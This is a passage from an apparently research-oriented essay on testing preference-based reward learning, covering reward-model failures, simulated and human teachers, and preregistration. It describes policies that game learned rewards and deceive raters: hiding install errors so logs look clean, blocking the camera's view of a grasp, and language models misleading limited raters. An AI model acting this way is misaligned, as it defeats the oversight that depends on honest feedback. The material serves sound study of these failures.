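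The fault must lie in the learned reward, because this design rules out the most obvious alternative explanations. The reward models had enough data and capacity to predict unseen comparisons. The learning algorithm did the tasks when given the true reward. It also optimized the learned reward well, since the last two columns show that the learned reward rated the failed policy above the successful one.

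The Reacher policy folded up the arm and spun it as fast as possible, because high joint speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the recordings. In Feeding, nearly every recorded spoon approached from in front of the face. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, so the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. Neither behaviour was in the recordings, so a test on similar recordings couldn't have revealed the error.

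Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions one at a time. Removing inputs that had no bearing on the true reward, such as joint speeds, greatly improved results on Reacher. The same change didn't help on Feeding, where the true reward depended on the misleading input. Larger reward networks gave no consistent improvement. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised success on Feeding from 5.7% to 60.3%, but on Reacher only from 4.0% to 10.0%.

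In the cleanest of these comparisons, the reward model for Feeding had no information about the food. The resulting policy succeeded 4.0% of the time, compared with 97.3% when the reward model had all the relevant inputs. A policy trained on the true reward with the same restricted inputs succeeded 99.0% of the time, so those inputs were sufficient for feeding the patient but not for learning the reward. The 97.3% success rate, far above the 60.3% in the main experiment, also shows that preference learning can succeed on Feeding.

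The researchers picked tasks that showed the failure, so three failures out of three don't show how common it is. Their appendix has a contrasting case in HalfCheetah, the running robot. With the largest dataset, the policy trained on the learned reward earned a true reward of 1,237, against 3,447 for the policy trained on the true reward. This was a different failure from the other three, because the learned reward ranked the two policies correctly, scoring the worse one 191 and the better one 816. The learning algorithm had failed to find the better behaviour. Tien and colleagues think the reward model succeeded because the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the model's inputs.

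All the comparisons in these experiments came before the policy was trained. In the full 2017 loop, raters would have seen the spinning arm and could have marked it down. The results are therefore good evidence against trusting a reward model because of its accuracy on a fixed dataset, but weaker evidence against methods that keep collecting new comparisons.

### Training new policies on a finished reward model

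Methods that keep collecting comparisons during training can hide a different failure, which is that the finished reward model may not be able to train a new policy from scratch. The usual test can miss this because it measures the policy that was trained alongside the reward model, with new comparisons collected as that policy improved. The failure matters to someone who wants to reuse the reward model with a better learning algorithm or a different kind of network, but not to someone who only wants the original policy.

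McKinney and colleagues tested this by freezing the reward model and training new policies on it from scratch, as an earlier Atari experiment had done on a smaller scale. On HalfCheetah, they collected 2,000 comparisons in every run but varied the original policy's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each training length, they learned ten reward models and trained five new policies on each, for a total of 50.

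More practice made the original policy better and the new policies worse. An evaluator who looked only at the original policy would have chosen the settings that produced the least reusable rewards. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a well-practised policy gives the raters mostly good behaviour to compare, so the reward model learns little about bad behaviour or the steps from bad to good. A new policy starts out behaving badly, so it needs that information. The comparisons they collected fit this explanation, since those from the 8-million-step setting were concentrated on high-reward behaviour, while those from the 1-million-step setting covered the whole range.

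The same researchers used a 20-by-20 gridworld to see the errors directly. A wall with a narrow gap divides the grid into an inside room, where the agent earns reward, and an outside room. The original policies mostly stayed inside, so the reward model had few comparisons from the outside room and sometimes gave cells there a very high score by accident. Some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing.

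Averaging five reward networks removed the problem, and every new policy did at least as well as its original. The networks made different accidental errors, so averaging reduced them. The original policies performed about the same with one network as with five, so the usual test would have shown no benefit.

McKinney and colleagues also reported an environment where the failure didn't appear. In a plain 10-by-10 room with a reward in one corner, more practice did not make the new policies significantly worse. They suggest that in a world this small a policy either finds the best behaviour or fails completely, so performance can't decline gradually. Because they reported this result, other evaluators can see that the room is too simple to test for the problem.

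### Hidden information

The failures described so far happened with simulated teachers that had access to the true reward. Human raters often have less information. In the 2017 experiments, raters approved of a robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. Lang and colleagues worked out mathematically when feedback based on a partial view will favour the wrong policy.

Let $G$ be the total true reward of an attempt, and $G_{\text{obs}}$ the total that the rater expects after seeing only the visible part. The rater may overestimate the attempt by $E^+ = \max(0,\ G_{\text{obs}}-G)$ or underestimate it by $E^- = \max(0,\ G-G_{\text{obs}})$. Let $J$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$ be the averages of $G$ and $G_{\text{obs}}$ over a policy's attempts, and put a bar over the errors for their averages. Then

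$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + \overline{E}^+ - \overline{E}^-$$

If the same situation always looks the same to the rater, standard preference learning with unlimited data finds a policy that maximizes $J_{\text{obs}}$, though people want one that maximizes $J$. Suppose the learned policy doesn't maximize $J$, and a policy that does maximize $J$ doesn't maximize $J_{\text{obs}}$. Compared with that policy, the learned one has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ but a lower $J$, so by the equation it must have a higher $\overline{E}^+$, a lower $\overline{E}^-$, or both.

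Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation, because the policy gains by making the rater overestimate it. They call the second overjustification, because the policy gives up true reward to avoid being underestimated. In a podcast interview, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (Filan), one of the researchers illustrates both with a child told to clean the house. The child might sweep dirt under the couch, which is deceptive inflation. Or the child might carry the broom through the living room on every trip so that the parents notice the work, which is overjustification.

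The paper's example is an agent that installs software while the rater reads only the log. The agent can install openly, install with error messages suppressed, or skip the installation. An empty log could mean that the agent skipped the installation or that it hid a failure. Suppose, for illustration, that a success is worth 6 points, a logged failure −5, a hidden failure −6, and skipping 0. The table gives each option's true average and the averages that a trusting rater and a suspicious rater would expect.

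| Option | True value, 50% chance of success | As it looks to a rater who thinks an empty log hides a failure 50% of the time | True value, 10% chance of success | As it looks to a rater who thinks so 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install openly | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.9 | −3.9 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.0 | 1.5 | −4.8 | −4.3 |
| Skip | 0.0 | −3.0 | 0.0 | −5.4 |

Hiding errors looks best to the trusting rater, although installing openly is actually best. After a hidden failure, the rater sees an empty log and expects 0.5 × (−6) = −3 points, which is better than the −5 of an error message. Hiding errors looks worse than showing them only when the rater is more than 5/6, or about 83%, sure that an empty log hides a failure. The suspicious rater is above that threshold, but skipping now looks worst even though it is the best choice, so the policy attempts an installation that will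 probably fail. Simulations by Lang and colleagues with the same two pairs of probabilities produced the same two choices.

They also calculated where the policy should switch from hiding errors to installing openly as the rater's suspicion and the penalty for hiding varied. The simulations matched the calculation exactly. In a second example, where the agent could produce long logs that the rater didn't want to read, all but four settings matched. The simulated rater followed the theory's model of belief and choice exactly, so this agreement confirms the calculations but doesn't show how suspicious real people are of an empty log.

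The result also applies to direct preference optimization, a popular way to train language models on preferences without a separate reward model. To test for this kind of failure, evaluators need a simulated teacher that sees only what a real rater would see.

### Isolated skills

Freire and colleagues give three rules for designing small tests: each task should test one thing, each should be as simple as possible, and the whole set should cover many abilities. They compare such tasks to the unit tests that programmers write for single parts of a program. Unit tests are less realistic than a test of the whole program, but they run quickly and show which part is broken.

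Their suite exposed a design flaw in a widely used version of the 2017 preference method. They ran it 15 times on each task with default settings, and the results varied greatly between runs. One task it did poorly on was Branching, which has ten two-way choices in a row, so random choices succeed once in 1,024 attempts. Algorithms that learn from an expert's demonstrations can copy the right path, but the preference method has to find it several times before it can learn much from the comparisons. Atari games that require long exploration test the same ability, but a low score there has more possible causes.

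Freire and colleagues traced the problem to how the method takes its segments from the current policy. Suppose the policy reaches an excellent situation that is new to the reward model. The model will give it an arbitrary score, probably lower than that of a fairly good situation it was trained on. Training then steers the policy away from the excellent situation, so the raters never compare it and the mistake is never corrected.

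They tried three repairs:

- slowing down the policy's learning, so that its behaviour stayed varied for longer;
- making the policy act at random 10% of the time while collecting segments for comparison;
- giving the policy a bonus for behaviour that had rarely appeared in comparisons.

All three improved the results on Branching, though slower learning helped only modestly. Occasional random actions were the safest choice because they did about as well as the original or better on every task. The bonus did badly on two tasks with many possible situations (following a curve and walking to a nearby goal on a large grid). Freire and colleagues suspect that it made the policy explore too much. A single large task would have combined the gain and the loss into one score.

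The suite also contains a task that favours preference learning. The expert's demonstrations start in one place and the learner starts in another, on a branch the expert never visits. Only the preference method succeeded, because raters can compare whatever the learner does there. Including this task makes the method's failures on other tasks more credible, because it suggests the suite wasn't built to make the method look bad.

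### Environments chosen to suit the method

Inventors of a method can also do the reverse and choose environments that break an assumption of rival methods but not of their own. *PB²* openly reports selecting environments that "specifically challenge the two key aspects of our method". The method trains three policies at once and rewards them for behaving differently, as long as they still do well on the learned reward. This is meant to find good behaviour that a single policy would miss, and to give raters pairs that are easy to tell apart.

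They therefore chose navigation tasks with only 10 or 20 comparisons, where a method can easily get stuck, and walking and running robots with a teacher that is unreliable when two options have similar scores. With a perfect teacher, PB² did about as well on the robots as QPA, a single-policy method that they regard as the state of the art. When the teacher answered at random for pairs whose scores differed by less than 10%, PB² earned about 750 on a walking task and QPA about 400.

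PB² had an advantage only when the researchers introduced the problem it should solve, which is good evidence that the mechanism works. Removing the reward for different behaviour also lowered the score on the walking task, so training several policies was not enough by itself.

But the experiments can't show that the need is common. The researchers chose the 10% threshold and don't measure how often real raters face pairs that similar. Allowing only a few comparisons also favours a method that explores widely. On one navigation task, PB²'s lead had already narrowed at ten comparisons. The researchers left out the robot-arm tasks in Meta-World, a standard collection, because those usually need 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons, which they consider unrealistic. That is fair if people will use the method with few comparisons, but it leaves open how PB² would do on those tasks.

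In a maze task, they also replaced the original reward, based on distance to the goal, with a handmade one that guides the agent along the corridors. They argue that this is closer to what people would prefer, which is plausible, since heading straight for the goal means hitting a wall. But they designed the method as well as the reward used to judge it, so results with both rewards would have been more convincing.

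Chen and colleagues also built their gridworlds together with a new method, one for avoiding misleading clues. Their method had the highest average on five of the six tasks. They reported that all four methods did poorly on the sixth, which involves walking to a particular door. An evaluator who builds environments for a new method should also report the tasks where it does poorly, and should add environments where the method's special feature isn't needed. If the method outperforms the others there too, the explanation for its success is probably wrong or incomplete.

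### A suite of known failures

Another way to limit this bias is to use failures that other people have already documented. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, took four environments from an earlier study of reward hacking, which is behaviour that raises the score being optimised while the real goal suffers. Each environment comes with a handwritten reward that has a known flaw:

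- In a pandemic simulation, the reward leaves out the political cost of lockdowns, so the policy keeps strict rules in place even when infections are low.
- In a diabetes simulation, it puts the cost of treatment first, so the policy sacrifices the patient's health to save money.
- In a traffic simulation, it counts average speed, so self-driving cars block a motorway entrance to keep other cars from slowing them down.
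- In a gridworld where the agent should water tomatoes, visiting the sprinkler makes every tomato look watered, so the agent never waters them all.

The method starts from the flawed reward and uses preferences to learn a correction. To find the flaw, it compares the current policy's behaviour with that of a reference policy, which need not be very good. Its average performance over three runs matched or beat that of every competing method in all four environments within the allowed number of comparisons.

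The researchers also tested their method where one of its assumptions fails. The method assumes that a handwritten reward scores bad behaviour too highly, so it favours lowering scores over raising them. The diabetes reward violates this assumption because it penalises good treatment for being expensive. The method still outperformed the alternatives there, and also in a version of the tomato task whose reward didn't score bad behaviour too highly. These results make the method more credible than another success under favourable conditions would have.

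They also trained new policies on the repaired rewards, and this worked reliably. When they trained policies for longer than the method had during the repair, results stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic simulations but eventually got worse in the diabetes simulation. The repaired diabetes reward was only good enough for the original amount of training.

A suite like this has an advantage over environments built for a new method because its flaws were known before the method existed and every method faces the same ones. But because it is a collection of failures, it can show which methods recover from a badly flawed reward, but not how often people write such rewards.

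### What small failures say about large systems

Many researchers will object that failures in toy tasks are weak evidence about large systems. A reward model with two small layers, trained on recordings of a robot arm, has little in common with a language model trained on much of the internet. The larger system may have learned enough to ignore a misleading clue, or may fail in ways that no gridworld could reproduce. McKinney and colleagues partly agree, warning that the changes that helped in their experiments, such as averaging several networks and training less, may not be the ones that help at a larger scale.

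A small task can refute a general claim. If someone says that a reward model with 97% accuracy on unseen comparisons is safe to train on, the spinning Reacher arm is a counterexample. It doesn't refute a narrower claim about large language models, but that claim needs its own evidence, and the small task shows what to look for. Lang and colleagues point to experiments in which language models learned to mislead raters who had limited time or saw only part of the situation, much as in the software example.

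A small task cannot measure how often a failure occurs. To measure this, an evaluator has to define the class of tasks that people care about, sample tasks from it without looking at the results, and count the failures.

Passing a small test is also weaker evidence than failing one. An evaluator who tested only in McKinney and colleagues' 10-by-10 room would have concluded that extra practice does not harm the learned reward, and would have missed the decline on HalfCheetah.

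## Choosing who states the preferences

Whoever answers the preference questions is part of the test environment, because the same method can succeed on a task with one teacher and fail with another, as happened on Qbert in the 2017 experiment. An evaluator has four main choices.

| Teacher | Cost | Repeatability | What it can reveal | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect program | Almost nothing | Exact | Whether the method can learn the task from correct answers | All effects of human error and taste |
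| A program with added errors | Almost nothing | Exact | How the method copes with one known kind of error | Errors the programmer didn't think of |
| Paid raters | Half an hour to 5 hours per task in the 2017 experiment, far more with several raters per question | Low, since new raters answer differently | Confusing clips, hidden information, a different idea of the task | The cause of a bad result, unless a program also answers the same questions |
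| The researchers themselves | A few hours | Low | Whether a well-informed person can teach the task at all | Whether someone who doesn't know the method could do it |

Researchers who label their own data know which behaviour they want and which answers help the method most. Their labels can show that a new behaviour is teachable, but the researchers should report that they supplied the labels themselves.

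### Programs that make mistakes

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark around simulated teachers with human-like flaws. All of them are versions of one program. Let $r_t$ be the true reward at moment $t$ of a segment that lasts $H$ moments. For each pair of segments, the program does the following:

1. It skips the question if both segments' total rewards are below a threshold $\delta_{\text{skip}}$.
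2. It declares a tie if the totals differ by less than a threshold $\delta_{\text{equal}}$.
3. Otherwise it picks segment 1 with the probability below.
4. It reverses its choice with probability $\epsilon$.

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(D_1-D_2)}}, \qquad D=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\,r_t$$

The number $\beta$ controls how reliably the program picks the better segment, and $\gamma$ controls how much it discounts the early part of a clip. The perfect teacher, which Lee and colleagues call Oracle, has an unlimited $\beta$, $\gamma = 1$, no reversals and both thresholds at zero. Each of the other five teachers changes one setting:

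- **Stoc** has $\beta = 1$, so it is unreliable on close pairs. It picks the better segment 73% of the time when the totals differ by 1, and 99% of the time when they differ by 5. Its error rate therefore depends on the scale of the task's rewards, and an evaluator who uses it should report how many answers were wrong.
- **Mistake** has $\epsilon = 0.1$. It reverses one answer in ten, however obvious the right answer is.
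- **Myopic** has $\gamma = 0.9$. In a segment of 50 moments, the last ten carry about 65% of the weight.
- **Skip** refuses to compare two bad segments. Its threshold is a tenth of what the current policy earns on average in a stretch of that length, so its standards rise as the policy improves.
- **Equal** uses the same amount as its threshold for a tie. If the policy earns 600 in an attempt of 1,000 moments, it averages 30 per 50-moment segment, and the threshold is 3. Equal would then call totals of 30 and 32 a tie.

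Lee and colleagues tested two methods, PrefPPO and PEBBLE, on four tasks. PrefPPO is the 2017 method with a newer learning algorithm. PEBBLE explores before asking its first question, and reuses old experience by rescoring it whenever the reward model changes. Both methods did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc, which give wrong answers at random.

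Lee and colleagues published these results as graphs. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) gives the numbers from a later experiment with the same code. The table shows each score as a fraction of the score from training on the true reward, averaged over training and over ten runs. The policies learned from 1,000 labels on Walker, 2,000 on Quadruped and 20,000 on each robot-arm task. The teacher called "noisy" in the paper is apparently Stoc.

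| Method and task | Oracle | Stoc | Mistake | Myopic | Skip | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE, Walker | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| PEBBLE, Quadruped | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| PEBBLE, Button Press | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| PEBBLE, Sweep Into | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| PrefPPO, Walker | 1.0 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
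| PrefPPO, Quadruped | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.89 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| PrefPPO, Button Press | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| PrefPPO, Sweep Into | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

PEBBLE lost about a tenth of its score on Walker, a fifth on Button Press, two fifths on Quadruped and half on Sweep Into when one answer in ten was reversed. A claim that a method tolerates 10% errors therefore needs to name the task. PrefPPO appears to tolerate errors on Button Press, but only because it hardly learned that task even from perfect answers. Small differences in the table mean little, since the standard deviation between runs was 0.15 to 0.28 for most of PEBBLE's scores.

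Equal did at least as well as Oracle in seven of the eight rows, so Oracle is not an upper limit. Lee and colleagues also noticed an advantage for Equal and Skip on Quadruped. One likely reason is that Oracle gives a definite answer even when two totals are almost identical, which trains the reward model to exaggerate a trivial difference.

Lee and colleagues also tried the 2017 method's allowance for random answers, but it barely helped on Walker with the Mistake teacher. They point out that any single flaw may not match real human behaviour, and that evaluators can combine several flaws in one teacher.

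### Errors that depend on the behaviour

The Mistake teacher is as likely to get an obvious pair wrong as a difficult one. People probably make more errors when two clips look alike or when a detail is hard to see. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, built simulated teachers whose errors depend on the pair in this way. One of them reverses an answer with probability

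$$N = \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{1}{d^2}\right)$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two segments, so similar segments attract more errors. Another makes its errors on the pairs where the reward model's own predicted totals are closest. Hybrid teachers combine two such rules. In every case, the researchers set the overall share of wrong answers at 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, and compared the result with the same share of errors spread evenly over all pairs.

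They mainly studied RIME, a method designed to withstand wrong labels. RIME compares each label with the reward model's current prediction, keeps labels that roughly agree with it, and corrects labels that strongly contradict it. This works well when errors fall on obvious pairs. If the reward model gives segment 1 a 95% chance of being preferred and a wrong label favours segment 2, the loss is −ln 0.05, or 3.0, and the label stands out. If the model gives segment 1 only a 55% chance, a wrong label produces a loss of 0.80 and a right one 0.60, so RIME can hardly distinguish them. Errors that depend on the behaviour tend to fall on pairs like this.

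On HalfCheetah with 40% of labels wrong, RIME scored 309 when the errors were evenly spread and 0.04 when they fell on pairs that were both similar and uncertain. PEBBLE, which has no protection against wrong labels, scored 234 with the first kind of error and 280 with the second. Which method ranks higher therefore depends on which kind of error the evaluator tests. Each score is an average of five runs that varied widely, so the exact values are uncertain, but RIME's drop is too large to be explained by ordinary variation.

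The overall pattern is less consistent. Li and colleagues compared eight kinds of dependent errors with evenly spread errors at four error rates. In their published scores, RIME did worse with the dependent errors in 30 of 32 comparisons on HalfCheetah, 24 of 32 on Quadruped and 11 of 32 on Walker. The eight comparisons at each error rate share one baseline, so a lucky baseline result would affect all eight. For one hybrid, the researchers also chose the mixture at each error rate after trying several. On Walker with 40% errors, mistakes on physically similar segments did less harm than evenly spread ones (a score of 360 against 120), probably because similar segments earn similar rewards, so a wrong answer about them matters little.

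Li and colleagues also report that methods without protection can beat RIME in most settings. RIME failed to come first in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. But they compared four methods, so if all were equally good, each would fail to come first 75% of the time. By that standard, RIME did badly on HalfCheetah and better than average on the other two.

The experiment with vision-language models as teachers gives another reason not to rely on the error rate alone. On CartPole, a small model gave the wrong answer 45.8% of the time, mostly on nearly identical images. The resulting policy scored −201, while a policy trained with the same share of random errors scored −2,237. None of these experiments involved human raters, so they show that the pattern of errors matters but not which pattern people produce. The teacher that errs where the reward model's predictions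 are uncertain is especially artificial, because a person can't see those predictions.

### People compared with a perfect program

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, directly compared policies trained on human labels with policies trained on labels from a perfect program. They recruited 2,033 people in 46 countries, who made about 280,000 judgments of a simulated two-legged robot that had to stand, walk or run. Fifty people judged each pair, and the majority answer became the label. For each task, the researchers collected ten rounds of 200 pairs while the policy trained. The table gives the scores as fractions of the score from training on the true reward.

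| Task | People, until the last round | Program, until the last round | People, after the last round | Program, after the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Policies trained by the two teachers performed almost equally well until the last round of feedback, after which those trained by the program did better. Metcalf and colleagues think people find it hard to guide a policy whose behaviour is already close to the goal. That may be right, but agreement between the raters rose during training from about 0.1 to 0.45, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. That would be odd if the questions were getting harder.

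Alternatively, people may have wanted something slightly different from what the true reward measures. The policy that learned to "walk" from human labels ran, with both feet off the ground at once. The researchers scored every policy by the true reward, so their results can't separate the two explanations. Asking people to compare the final policies could have done so.

Early in training, human labels produced better policies than the program's labels did. In the first round, Metcalf and colleagues had people and the program judge the same pairs of clips, then briefly trained a policy on each set of labels. The policies trained on human labels scored 0.66 on standing, 0.87 on walking, and 1.01 on running, compared with 0.54, 0.69, and 0.96 for those trained on the program's labels. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the difference to ties, since people often called two clumsy clips equal and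 the program never did. This is consistent with the B-Pref experiments, where Equal, the simulated teacher that can declare ties, also did well.

The majority of human raters and the program agreed on only 58% of the running pairs, yet the policies trained on their answers performed about equally. Low agreement is therefore a warning about the teacher, but it does not prove that the policy will perform worse. Evaluators also should not limit human data to the pairs on which raters agree, because training on the 100 pairs with the most agreement gave 0.56 on walking, compared with 0.87 for 100 random pairs, and also did worse on standing.

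The ten runs behind each human score drew their labels from the same pool, so they give little evidence of how another crowd would have answered. The study also used only one learning method, so it can't show whether methods would rank in the same order with labels from people as with labels from programs. Metcalf and colleagues complain that earlier researchers who used human feedback usually tried it only on the method they were introducing.

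### Judging decisions instead of adding up rewards

All the simulated teachers described so far decide which segment is better from its rewards. Most preference-learning methods make the same assumption, so these teachers can't expose it as wrong. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people often judge how good the decisions in a segment were. They measure this by regret, which is the amount of reward that the decisions gave up. In a task without chance events, the regret of a segment is

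$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \left[R + V^*(\text{end})\right]$$

where $R$ is the segment's summed reward and $V^*$ is the most reward that anyone could still collect from a given situation. A perfect segment has a regret of zero. The usual Bradley-Terry model and the regret model are then

$$P_{\text{sum}}(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}, \qquad P_{\text{regret}}(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{regret}_2-\text{regret}_1)}}$$

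Suppose a delivery van is five steps from its destination and loses 1 point with each step. A coin worth 1 point lies in the opposite direction. In segment 1, the van takes two steps towards the destination. In segment 2, it takes two steps away and picks up the coin.

| | Summed reward | Best possible total from the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment 1, towards the destination | −2 | −3 | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 |
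| Segment 2, away from it, with the coin | −1 | −7 | −5 − (−1 − 7) = 3 |

The summed-reward model gives a 73% probability that a person will choose segment 2. The regret model gives a 95% probability for segment 1, and most people would probably agree that segment 1 is better because it drives towards the destination. When luck plays a part, Knox and colleagues compare each action with the best action available at that moment, so buying a winning lottery ticket counts as just as poor a decision as buying a losing one.

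The researchers tested both models on 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who compared short trips by a delivery van on a 10-by-10 map. The regret model predicted the answers better, and rewards learned with it led to better policies. This was true even though the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help the summed-reward model, which produced policies worse than random movement without them. However, the evidence comes from one small map and from people who had been taught its rewards and had practised driving the van. Someone judging an unfamiliar robot may not know which action was best.

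An evaluator can avoid part of the disagreement by choosing suitable segments. The two models make identical predictions if the task has no chance events and both segments begin in the same situation and continue to the end of the attempt. If short clips are unavoidable, the evaluator can add a simulated teacher that prefers the segment with less regret. This requires $V^*$, which is easy to calculate on a small grid but must be approximated on a robot.

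### Changing how people compare

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people fit the model instead of finding a model that fits people. They did this in three ways:

- They showed raters each segment's calculated regret or summed reward. Raters then followed whichever model the researchers had chosen, but this works only when someone already knows the true reward.
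- They trained raters to apply one of the models. This also worked closely on the task used for training. When raters had to apply the lesson to a new task, the training failed for one of the models, perhaps because it had tired them.
- They changed only the wording of the question. This moved answers in the intended direction, but the effect was statistically significant only for some models in some settings.

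The wording of the instructions is therefore an experimental setting, as the 2017 result on Ant also suggests, so a report should print it in full. A test with trained raters will probably make the method look better than it will be in use if its eventual users won't get the same training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also mention earlier experiments in which people changed their answers because they believed the answers would train an AI system, so an evaluator should record what raters knew about how their answers would be used.

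### Whether human studies can rank methods

Lee and colleagues call human input "prohibitive" for testing candidate methods quickly, and many researchers consider human studies too small and noisy to rank methods. A rough calculation supports them when the methods are close. In the experiments of *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, PEBBLE scored 0.74 on Walker with 500 perfect labels, with a standard deviation of 0.18 between runs, and a rival called SURF scored 0.78, with a standard deviation of 0.12. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about

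$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{\text{difference}^2}$$

runs per method, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two standard deviations. Here that is about 230 runs. At 500 labels per run and three to five seconds per label, they would take about 95 to 160 hours of judging for each method.

The better version of the paper's own method scored 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.17. Confirming its lead of 0.16 over PEBBLE would take about 19 runs per method, or 8 to 13 hours of judging. Differences between raters would raise both figures, but an ordinary research budget could cover a study of this larger gap.

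The noise that the objection attributes to people also comes mostly from the learning algorithm. The standard deviations in this calculation come from runs with a simulated teacher that never made a mistake, and ten simulated runs can't separate 0.74 from 0.78 either. Besides ranking methods, human studies can reveal failures. A few human-labelled runs were enough to reveal the failure on Qbert and the robot hand that fooled its raters.

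### A rule for claims and human checks

Experiments with a simulated teacher can support a claim that specifies how the teacher answers, such as "with one answer in ten reversed at random, the method kept 90% of its score on Walker". They can also support a comparison of two methods under that teacher, and they are the best way to find out why a method fails. They can't show that a method works with people, withstands human error in general, or needs a certain number of human labels.

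A paper that makes any of those wider claims should include at least this check:

1. Save 200 pairs of segments from the simulated runs, spread over early, middle and late training.
2. Ask three people who didn't work on the method to judge every pair, with the instructions that real users would get, and let them answer "equal" or "can't tell".
3. Report how often the majority agrees with the simulated teacher at each stage, and whether the disagreements fall mainly on similar segments.
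4. If the disagreements follow a pattern, build the same pattern into the simulated teacher and repeat the main comparison.
5. Train the new method and its closest rival at least once each on human answers. Then ask people who don't know which is which to compare the final behaviour.

At three to five seconds per answer, the 600 judgments in step 2 take less than an hour in total. If the people and the program agree on 75% of the 200 pairs, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a badly unrealistic teacher. Step 5 takes more work and can't settle which method is better, but people may notice a policy that scores well while doing the wrong thing.

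## Stating expected failures before running the experiment

An evaluator who builds an environment to break one of a method's assumptions already expects the method to fail there. Writing down and dating that expectation before the first run takes little time and makes the result better evidence. Pre-registration is a fuller form of this practice. The researcher records the hypotheses, measures and planned analysis before seeing any results.

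### How much a correct prediction proves

A predicted failure supports an explanation only if the failure would have been less likely had the explanation been wrong. Suppose an evaluator thinks that the 2017 method failed on Qbert because short clips of the game confused the raters. The evaluator predicts that the method will also fail with human raters on a second game with confusing clips. If the explanation is right, the evaluator expects this failure with 90% probability. If it is wrong, the method might still fail for some other reason, and the evaluator puts that chance at 30%. The odds in favour of the explanation then change by this rule:

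$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{failure if the explanation is right})}{P(\text{failure if it is wrong})}$$

The failure multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.3, or 3. Suppose the evaluator had instead picked a game on which almost every method fails, so that failure was 95% likely if the explanation was right and 90% likely if it was wrong. The same result would then multiply the odds by only 1.06. The table shows both cases for an evaluator who starts out 50% confident in the explanation.

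| Chance of failure if right | Chance of failure if wrong | Confidence after a failure | Confidence after a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |

The date of a prediction matters because anyone who has seen the results can easily find an explanation that fits them. With simulated labels, the 2017 method never matched direct training on two of its seven Atari games, Space Invaders and Breakout. There are 21 ways to choose two games out of seven, so a property that picks out two games at random has a 1 in 21 chance of picking out those two. An evaluator who names one such property beforehand has a less than 5% chance of a lucky match, but one who looks through 15 unrelated properties afterward has a 52% chance of finding at least one that fits perfectly.

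### What to write down

A written prediction should be specific enough that a stranger can tell from the results whether it came true. The invented example below is based on the robot hand that fooled its raters by blocking the camera's view of an object.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Date and place | 3 March, on a public registry, before any run in this environment |
| Environment | A simulated arm has to lift a cube while one fixed camera films it |
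| Teacher | A program that sees only the camera image and prefers the clip in which the cube seems to be in the gripper for longer; 1,000 answers |
| Measure | The share of 100 test attempts that end with the cube at least 5 cm above the table, averaged over ten training runs |
| Threshold | Below 20% with one camera, and above 70% when the teacher also gets a view from the side |
| Mechanism | The policy learns to hold the gripper between the cube and the camera |
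| Confidence | 60% that the whole prediction comes true: 90% if the mechanism is right, 15% if it is wrong |
| Result that would count against it | Success of 20% or more with one camera, or of 70% or less with two, or a gripper that blocks the view in fewer than half of the failed attempts |

The second camera restores the broken assumption. The confidence figures assume that the evaluator starts out 60% sure of the mechanism. That rises to 90% if the prediction comes true and falls to 15% if it doesn't.

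Preregistrations of language model experiments need more detail because small changes to a prompt can change the result. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) provides a template that covers the full prompt, the settings that control how randomly the model writes, the exact version of the dataset, and a rule for handling answers that a program can't read.

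Thresholds are what researchers are most tempted to adjust later. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) tested whether training a small language model with direct preference optimization damages its other skills. Yuan's registered plan counted a skill as preserved only if the average change in accuracy was smaller than 5 percentage points in at least seven of eight training runs, and the margins of error also stayed within that limit.

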